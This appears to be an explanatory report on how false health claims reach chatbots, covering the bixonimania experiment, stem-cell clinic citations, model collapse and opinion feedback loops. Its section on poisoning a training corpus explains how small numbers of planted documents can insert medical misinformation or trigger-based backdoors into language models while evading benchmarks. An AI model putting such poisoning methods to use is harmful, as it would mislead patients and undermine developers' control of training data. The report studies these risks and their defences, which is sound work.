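Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how web pages end up in training data, mainly through Common Crawl, a huge public web archive. But training is unlikely to explain the first answers. Copilot gave its answer four weeks after the first blog post and almost two weeks before the first paper. Companies usually take months to train and test a model, so Copilot probably found the blog posts through a web search.

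The chatbot might also have been guessing. A chatbot might call any medical-sounding word a rare condition if the user asks about it as though it were real. Researchers could check this by asking about another invented disease that appears nowhere online. Better evidence that chatbots had picked up the team's texts comes from conversations in which Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms and the chatbot eventually named the invented disease.

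Training could also have contributed by 2026, since many newer models learned from text collected after the papers appeared. We can't tell from ChatGPT's contradictory answers that March which route was responsible. Its searches may have returned different pages, or randomness in text generation may have changed its answers. Asking the same model repeatedly with web search turned off would show what it had learned in training.

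### How many people heard about it?

Nobody knows how many users heard about bixonimania from a chatbot, or whether any of them believed it. *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that chatbots misled users but gives no number.

The number was probably small. People who had never heard the name had no reason to ask about it. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, chatbots suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, and mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled those out. In the public chat logs described earlier, more than half of health conversations ended after one answer, so most people asking about pink eyelids would have stopped before the chatbot mentioned bixonimania.

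Bixonimania never circulated widely enough to count as a health myth. The only people on record as having taken the disease seriously are researchers who cited it, and they may have found it through an ordinary search. The experiment shows that a false claim can get into chatbots' answers, but not that it then spreads among people.

### Poisoning a training corpus

Data poisoning means deliberately placing false text where a model will learn from it. Alber, Yang and Alyakin simulated such an attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025). They inserted AI-written medical misinformation into the Pile, a popular collection of training text, and tested models trained on the result. One of their examples was a fabricated study claiming that surgeons can safely open a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

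NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical output. Widely used medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. An audit could miss poisoning in the same way if none of its questions covered the poisoned subject.

False claims that make up only one word in 100,000 of a training corpus can be a large share of its text on a particular medical subject, because most of the corpus is about other things. If 0.004% of a corpus concerns a certain drug, and false claims about the drug replace unrelated text amounting to another 0.001%, those claims make up a fifth of the text about the drug.

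Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that at least one kind of attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the size of the model and its training set. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Documents that made up 0.001% of the smallest training set would make up only about 0.00002% of the largest, yet they would work about as well.

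However, these attacks planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary training text rarely contradicts a backdoor, because nobody else writes about the trigger, whereas a false claim about vaccines competes with all the other training text about them. We therefore expect the finding to apply better to obscure health claims than to the myth that vaccines cause autism. Leading chatbots also probably use models with far more than 13 billion parameters.

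These experiments show that poisoning is possible, but not that anyone has used it to plant a health myth in a major chatbot. DeVerna and colleagues say that businesses promoting unproven remedies and governments seeking to weaken another country's health have a motive to spread false health content. The businesses don't need to poison training data if chatbots already retrieve their websites.

### Links to stem cell clinics

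The study that Simon Fraser University reported in November 2026 measured how often this happens when people ask about stem cells. The researchers asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?", testing from London, Paris, New York, Toronto and Montreal. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, of which 49.1% led to research institutions, 23.4% to for-profit businesses selling treatments, and 3.7% to governments and other public institutions.

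| Chatbot | Share of links that led to sellers |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

A chatbot that links to a clinic may not be recommending its treatment. It might cite the page for a definition, or to describe a claim that it goes on to reject. But even a cautious answer can lead the parent of an autistic child to a business they would not otherwise have found. Many of the stem cell businesses made unsupported claims about treating autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. Jeremy Snyder, the study's lead author, also worries that chatbots present these sites' claims as established fact, with a small link to a source that looks reputable.

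About 200 of the links to sellers led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that is unrelated to stem cells. The researchers had not asked about this therapy. They believe the clinics published pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. If so, a technique for attracting visitors from search engines also works on chatbots.

This problem dates back to at least May 2024, when The Niche, a specialist blog, found that Google's AI Overviews on stem cells used the websites of unproven clinics as sources more often than not (*Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far*, 2024). The blog discussed only three examples in detail, so we can't use it to measure whether Google has improved since.

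Some of the health pages that chatbots cite are probably AI-written, but we know of no study that has counted them. They are hard to count because they often don't show how they were produced. DeVerna and colleagues also warn that groups of AI agents can make a health claim look as though many independent people support it. A chatbot that treats agreement between sources as a sign of accuracy could then mistake one person's claim for a consensus.

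### Why obscure claims get in more easily

The sources that chatbots cite are usually better than stem cell clinics' websites. EMARKETER's *AI chatbots answer health queries using a mix of health media* describes an analysis of 5,472 citations in answers to consumer health questions from August 2025. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity most often cited health media such as Mayo Clinic and Healthline. Sellers of a treatment are more likely to be cited when few others have written about it.

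Suppose a training corpus contains 10,000 statements that vaccines don't cause autism and 1,000 that they do. Adding 100 more false statements raises the false share from 9.1% to 9.9%. If the corpus contains only five true and five false statements about an obscure supplement, adding 100 false statements about it raises the false share from 50% to 95%. Models don't simply count statements, but a false claim can more easily shape their answers when it appears in nearly all the training text on a subject.

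The difference can be even greater when a chatbot searches the web. In spring 2024, a search for "bixonimania" could return only the team's own pages and pages that repeated them, because experts had no reason to refute a disease they had never heard of. A new page claiming that vaccines cause autism would have to outrank many rebuttals before a chatbot was likely to use it.

This protection is incomplete. The CDC's rewritten page gave the autism myth an official source without anyone planting thousands of pages. New variations on an old myth can also start with few refutations. A false claim about an ingredient in a newly approved vaccine might initially get into chatbot answers as easily as an invented disease, even if it repeats familiar arguments.

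Claims that are easy to insert tend to reach fewer people because few users ask about them. If such a claim has a reproduction number of 0.5, each person who picks it up from a chatbot and shares it starts a chain that averages two sharers, including that person. For the claim to spread widely, the chatbot itself would have to keep convincing new people. The claim could still do serious harm within a small group, such as parents looking for a treatment for cerebral palsy.

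### Keeping false claims out

The stem cell study suggests that choosing sources carefully can help. Llama and Grok answered questions on the same subjects, but the share of links that led to sellers was about 66 times higher for Llama. Grok's low figure shows that a chatbot can discuss stem cells while hardly ever citing people who sell them, though it doesn't show that Grok's answers were more accurate. A ranking system also has to check whether a source's credentials are real, since the university in the bixonimania papers was made up.

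Developers can also filter documents before training. One of the bixonimania papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up", so a language model used as a filter could easily have rejected it. Osmanovic Thunström had expected some kind of filter to stop the papers. But she had filled them with jokes on purpose, and a filter that caught them might still miss a competent fraud, because somebody who wanted to deceive would leave the jokes out.

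Retraction notices clearly identify papers that a chatbot should ignore, but they often come late. The dark circles paper was available for 16 months before *Cureus* retracted it, and the second bixonimania paper stayed up for 23 months. A retraction also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from a paper, and older copies of the paper may not carry the notice. Chatbots could avoid some of these problems by checking papers against a current list of retractions each time they answer.

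The change in chatbots' answers after April 2026 is only weak evidence that retractions work. The withdrawals came within days of widespread news coverage, nearly all of which described bixonimania as fake. A chatbot that searched for the word would have found this coverage even if it never checked for retractions. Models had also changed since 2024, and OpenAI told *Nature* that its technology had become better at providing accurate medical information.

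Labels on AI-written text could help chatbots give less weight to health pages that AI wrote and no one reviewed. DeVerna and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to add machine-readable marks to what their generative AI systems produce. However, people who spread false claims on purpose could use software that adds no marks, and many false health pages are written by humans.

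If false text gets through, a chatbot can check its answer before the user sees it. Alber and colleagues proposed comparing answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content that poisoned models produced. The check works with any model and runs on consumer hardware.

The check could catch most harmful answers and still be impractical if it also blocks many good ones. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 answers are harmful, and the check catches 92 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would then flag 495 sound answers, more than five for every harmful one it caught. The database would also need regular updates, or the check might reject correct answers based on new research.

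## What happens when chatbot output becomes training data

A chatbot's answers can influence later chatbots in two ways, which together make up the retraining loop. In the direct loop, text written by a model enters the next training corpus, for example because a supplement seller publishes an AI-written page. In the loop through people, a parent reads an answer, changes their mind and explains the new view on a forum in their own words, and a later model is trained on the post. *Technohybridism* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a closed technical loop and an open social one, and notes that the social loop can have effects even if nobody retrains a model. Unlike data poisoning, neither loop requires anyone to intend harm.

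Researchers can roughly measure the direct loop with software that detects AI-written text, but not the loop through people, because people write that text themselves.

### How much health text AI writes

The closest available figures on AI-written health pages are broken down by type of web address. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from the Common Crawl web archive. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 490,000 English-language pages from the same archive. Both counted pages that AI had written or edited.

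| Pages | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24% | 10% (English only) |
| .com | 29.5% | About 10% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | About 1% |
| .gov | 5.8% | About 1% |

The gap is even wider for English pages alone, for which Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8%. Both teams used the same detector, but Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages and corrected for both detectors' errors, including AI text they missed. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with very little text. Their corrected figures are probably closer to the truth, but a threefold gap shows how uncertain these estimates are.

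Both teams found much less AI text on government and university sites. Visokay and colleagues also found less on the most widely linked sites (11.6%) than on the least linked ones (27.5%), which include small businesses and personal pages. A chatbot that retrieves pages from well-known health organisations may therefore take in less AI text than a model trained on the whole web. The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, although only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew's methodology.

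Medical researchers use AI for writing too. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for sudden increases in certain style words across more than 15 million abstracts. They estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024, and 40% in some groups of papers. The share may be lower in the rest of a paper. *Prevalence of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Text in Neurosurgical Publications* examined 100 articles and flagged 8.2% of segments from abstracts but only 1.7% of all segments. *Opinion paper*, an article on generative AI and the measurement of science, cautions that findings from abstracts may not apply to full texts. It adds that the telltale word "delve" became less common after researchers drew attention to it, so methods that rely on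 such words may become less sensitive.

These shares overstate how many claims come from a model. A doctor who asks a chatbot to fix the English in an abstract is still reporting their own results. AI text also isn't necessarily less accurate. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more factual errors (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27). The study compared only 33 months, so it could have missed a modest effect, and it did not examine health separately. It also found that AI-written sites were more similar to each other in meaning than other sites were.

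### Model collapse

Model collapse is the gradual loss of information when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish two stages. In early collapse, the model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output varies little and hardly resembles the original data.

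Models trained on earlier models' output get worse mainly because of sampling. If one sentence in a million mentions a rare side effect, a model that writes 500,000 sentences will probably never mention it, and the next model then has nothing to learn it from. Models also make errors because they can't represent every pattern in the data or because training fits the patterns imperfectly. Later models can copy these errors and add to them.

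Shumailov and colleagues tested this by repeatedly fine-tuning (further training) OPT-125m, a small language model, on text produced by the previous generation of the model. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first generation continued with a muddled paragraph about architecture, while the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

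In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier experiments mostly discarded old data in each round, whereas developers usually add new data to what they have. The researchers trained small language models on short children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, the error on test stories rose with every round. When the output was added to the existing data, the error stayed the same or fell.

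They also proved a version of this result for linear models, a simple kind of statistical model. If the first model's error is E, then after n rounds the error is:

with replacement: nE

with accumulation: at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)E

The second sum never exceeds about 1.64, however many rounds there are, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the accumulated data. Accumulating data therefore limits the damage but does not prevent all of it. In an experiment with images of faces, the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

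Later studies disagree about how well real data protects against collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that a high enough share of real data keeps them stable. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because some researchers call any lasting loss "collapse" while others use the word only for an error that grows without limit.

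Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured how much different amounts of fresh human text help. Le trained a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then on its own output for 12 generations. With no fresh text, only 20% of the rare words in the first generation's training text remained at the end. The figure was 49% with 10% fresh text in each generation, 75% with 30% and 86% with 50%. The web still contains much more human text than that, if the estimates above are roughly right. We therefore don't expect leading chatbots to start producing nonsense, but they could gradually lose rare medical facts.

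### Would collapse remove myths or rare truths?

Collapse does not selectively remove health myths, because a claim's survival depends on how often it appears, regardless of whether it is true. Shumailov and colleagues show that if each generation copies the last perfectly apart from random sampling, one item eventually makes up all of the data. The chance that a given item does so equals its original share of the data.

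Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a corpus contains 10,000 statements that vaccines don't cause autism and 1,000 that they do. If every later corpus is a random sample from the one before, the myth has a 91% chance of eventually disappearing and a 9% chance of replacing the truth entirely. Averaged over many repetitions of this process, the myth's share stays at 9% in every generation, so sampling alone doesn't tend to dampen or amplify myths.

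It also acts very slowly on common claims. By a standard formula from population genetics, either the true or the false statements would disappear after roughly 6,700 generations, with 11,000 statements per generation. For an obscure supplement with five true and five false statements, this would take about 14 generations, and half the time only the false statements would remain. Even 14 generations is a long time if each one is a new model release, and fresh text would slow the process further or prevent it.

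Medical experiments show that rare facts can disappear when models train only on AI-written text. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, repeatedly trained models on AI-written medical records. By the fourth generation, the generated reports they examined no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures, and mostly kept common findings such as pneumonia. The rate of false reassurance, where a model issued a reassuring report despite a life-threatening condition, tripled to 40%. Mixing in real records and filtering for quality preserved much more variety, but generating more synthetic data did not prevent this loss.

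These models were trained only on their predecessors' output, which is much harsher than training on the web. But if a chatbot similarly lost information about a real but rare vaccine side effect, its answers would sound more reassuring than the evidence justifies. A parent whose child had that side effect might then stop trusting the chatbot's correct answers about vaccines and autism.

Filtering can worsen the loss of rare content if it selects for text that looks typical. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's output that the model rated most likely, the text retained 5% of its original rare words, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. A filter like this might remove a strange new health myth, but it could equally remove the only page explaining that a popular supplement doesn't work.

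Copying can also preserve claims that used to be true. Le describes the share of facts that a series of models holds in the long run as:

q = φ/(1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))

Here φ is the chance that fresh text supplies a fact, σ is the chance that copying preserves it, and u is the chance that the fact changes between generations. If φ is 0.3 and σ is 0.9, the models eventually hold 81% of facts if no facts change, but the share falls to about 60% if a fifth of them change between generations.

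Le tested this with 2,000 fictional people who sometimes moved to another city. When 30% of the training text was fresh and 40% of people moved between model generations, models trained further from their predecessor named an outdated city for 21% of people. The figure was 8% for models that started again from the original OPT-125m each time, and at most 3% for models trained only on fresh text. Chatbots could give outdated medical advice in the same way on subjects where the advice changes often, such as vaccination schedules. On vaccines and autism, though, being somewhat out of date may help, because older text includes the CDC's former statement that there is no link.

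### When people carry the answers back

Chatbots can affect training data through people, by changing what they believe and write. In the conspiracy trials described earlier, people who had talked to a chatbot arguing against their theory were much less willing to publish a post supporting it. If that also happens with vaccine myths, later models will learn from fewer posts that repeat them. A chatbot that endorses a neglected myth could instead lead people to write more posts repeating it.

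Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, built a model of this loop. Each person starts with an independent, imperfect estimate of some quantity. They then repeatedly average the opinions of the people they listen to, and the AI learns from everybody's current opinions:

m(t) = α₁p₁(t) + … + αₙpₙ(t)

a(t + 1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)m(t)

pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ)[Tᵢ₁p₁(t) + … + Tᵢₙpₙ(t)] + βᵢa(t)

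Here pᵢ is person i's opinion and a is the AI's answer. The training weight αᵢ is how much person i's opinion counts in the training data, which might depend on how much they post. Tᵢⱼ is how much person i listens to person j, and βᵢ is how much they rely on the AI. The higher ρ is, the more the AI repeats its previous answer instead of updating to match current opinion.

Everyone eventually agrees in this model, with or without AI. Acemoglu and colleagues compare the final consensus with the simple average of all the starting estimates, which is the best anyone could do with the information available. They derive a formula for the consensus:

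p** = (α + zT)p(0)/(1 + z₁ + … + zₙ), where z = (1 − ρ)α[I − (I − B)T]⁻¹

In this formula, p(0) lists the starting estimates, I is the identity matrix, and B is a matrix with the values of βᵢ on its diagonal.

In a simple example, two equal groups start with estimates of 1 and 0 for, say, the chance that a new supplement helps with sleep. The best estimate from this information is 0.5. Members of the first group give 90% of their attention to their own group and 10% to the other. Members of the second give 30% to the first group and 70% to their own, so T has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). Without AI, everyone ends up at 0.75 because the first group has more influence.

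Now suppose everyone gives the AI a weight of β = 0.2, with ρ = 0.5. If both groups count equally in training, the consensus is about 0.64, closer to 0.5 than without AI. If the first group gets 90% of the training weight, the consensus is about 0.82, further from 0.5 than without AI. At 75%, the consensus is the same as without AI, because the first group's training weight matches the influence that group already had.

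| Training weight on the first group | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | ρ = 0.5 | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

With equal weights, slow updating helps because the AI keeps repeating an average of the original, independent estimates. A fast-updating AI soon learns from opinions that the louder group has already influenced. With lopsided weights, slow updating makes the result slightly worse because the AI stays close to a biased starting point.

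A developer who knew exactly who listens to whom and how much each group relies on AI could choose good training weights however fast the AI updates. Nobody knows this in practice, so Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether any one choice of weights would improve the consensus across a wide range of possible societies, each with a majority and a minority that mostly talk among themselves. If the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, essentially no choice does. Below that threshold, a range of weights works. The proof covers many levels of segregation, including societies where people are more than 20 times as likely to connect within their group as outside it.

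Overrepresenting the majority is particularly harmful. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and gets more than 80% of the training weight, the AI always makes the consensus worse. Giving the minority extra weight can help when the groups are moderately segregated, but it can overcorrect when they mix freely or hardly talk to each other.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that if each subject has its own AI that learns only from people with first-hand knowledge of that subject, the consensus on every subject is better than it would be with no AI. Replacing these local systems with a single global one makes the consensus worse on at least one subject, because the same training weights can't favour the right experts on every subject.

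This result assumes that somebody has already identified the people who know the subject. A vaccine chatbot trained on the work of paediatricians would meet that condition, but parents on a forum that blames vaccines for their children's autism would think the same of a chatbot trained on their posts. The experts' chatbot also has to persuade people outside their group. In the earlier simulations, where the AI oracle was not retrained, an accurate oracle achieved little when people ignored answers far from their own views.

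### Counting the same opinion twice

People can also become too confident if they don't realise that an AI learned from people like them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of N − 1 people and one AI trying to estimate an unknown quantity. The people keep collecting their own evidence and treat the AI's answer as independent evidence. But the AI's answer partly reflects what they told it earlier, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

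Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI. When people's confidence passes through the AI and back to everyone, it is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, and new evidence can't outweigh it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is then certain to settle on a false value. In simulations, the group reached the truth when the number was 0.9, and settled on a false value in all 15 runs when it was 1.1.

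With 100 people, the danger begins when λ₁ and λ₂ are both just above 0.1. The threshold would be lower with millions of users if the AI trusted each of them as much as before, but Qiu and colleagues note that people usually trust each member of a large group less. If the AI divides a fixed amount of trust among all its users, the number of users does not affect the threshold.

"False" here means anything other than exactly the true value. The proof doesn't establish how large the error is, and the group's early evidence largely determines the value it settles on. If many people start with good evidence, that value could be close enough to the truth for practical purposes. If a group permanently settled on slightly overestimating a vaccine's risk, that would matter much less than if it settled on believing the vaccine causes autism.

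Qiu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model. The simulated people thought the authority was an expert, but it knew only what they believed. They discussed four opinions from Reddit, including one about whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, views that were divided at first moved close to one extreme. The simulated people received no new evidence, and they all ran on the same model, so some of the agreement may come from the model's own biases.

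The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from a site that gave people free access to ChatGPT models. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety in these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Variety across all subjects fell in both groups.

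They then looked for sudden changes in these trends when the site switched to a new model version. By their main measure, variety began to fall faster, or rise more slowly, after all three switches they could study. They also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for differences between individuals. All six measures pointed towards less variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

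The drops may have other explanations. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to another, or a new version may have attracted more questions about the tasks it was better at. The site also had no GPT-4 data for four months. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, and call their evidence preliminary. Less variety in conversation also doesn't mean more false beliefs. For example, opinions about vaccines would become less varied if a chatbot persuaded most believers to drop the autism myth.

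### Who keeps finding things out?

Le's paper also models how people choose between asking an AI and finding an answer themselves. In the model, a correct answer is worth 1, finding it yourself takes effort valued at c, and asking the AI takes almost no effort. People switch to the AI as long as it leaves them better off. As they switch, they write less new material for the next AI to learn from. The switching stops when the AI's accuracy has fallen to 1 − c. If c is 0.3, the AI is right 70% of the time and people are, on average, no better off than they were without it.

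This bleak result depends on everyone needing the same effort to find the answer. When Le let that effort vary from 0 to 0.6, the AI was right 81% of the time, and the average benefit rose from 0.70 to 0.84. People who would have struggled most to find the answer gained the most. If people can check an answer with an effort of only 0.05 and look further only when it is wrong, the average benefit rises to about 0.93, even if everyone needs the same effort to find the answer. Le has not tested these predictions on real users.

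The model fits some health questions better than others. A parent can't learn from experience whether vaccines cause autism, and researchers will keep studying the question even if parents ask ChatGPT. But people do learn from experience which side effects of a medicine bother them most, and they share what they learn on forums. If they ask a chatbot instead of posting, as programmers did when they left Stack Overflow, later chatbots may have few recent accounts to train on.

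### Evidence from outside the loop

The main objection to the models from Acemoglu's and Qiu's teams is that their AI learns only from what people believe. Nobody in Acemoglu and colleagues' model gets new evidence after the start. People do in Qiu and colleagues' model, but that evidence reaches the AI only through their opinions. Real chatbots also learn from clinical trials and medical guidelines, and developers filter training data and correct bad answers.

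We can add outside evidence to the two-group example. Suppose a share e of what the AI learns in each round comes from trials that give the true value, τ, and the rest comes from people's opinions:

a(t + 1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)[(1 − e)m(t) + eτ]

Everyone now reaches the truth eventually, whatever the training weights, as long as e is above zero, but it takes longer with less evidence. With β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5 as before, the remaining error halves about every 8 rounds if e is 0.5, every 47 rounds if e is 0.1, and every 480 rounds if e is 0.01. Rounds have no fixed length in reality, but if a round were a month, these times would be about eight months, four years and 40 years. In this extension, which is our own, even a small amount of reliable evidence changes the long-run result.

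For the autism myth, e should be high, given the number of large studies. The audits also suggest that models have become better at correcting false medical assumptions since 2024, even as AI text spread quickly across the web. Any harm from the retraining loop has so far not cancelled out other improvements. We therefore think retraining alone is unlikely to make leading chatbots endorse this myth.

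The objection is weaker when there is little evidence. If a supplement has had only two small trials, most of the text about it comes from sellers and customers, and some customers may be repeating what a chatbot told them. Developers can't correct an answer if nobody knows the right one. They may also have trouble removing AI-written text. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known ways to reduce collapse assume that developers control the loop, know which model produced the text, or have labels identifying good data. A developer who collects pages from the open web often has none of these.

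Official sources can also disagree, as the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics now do about vaccines and autism. If the AI in our example learns from two such authorities, everyone eventually settles on an average of their positions, weighted by how much the developer trusts each one. A developer that ranks sources by the quality of their evidence would give the CDC's new page little weight. One that automatically trusts government health agencies would bring the disagreement into its training data, and people who read its chatbot's answers would then repeat it in their own posts.
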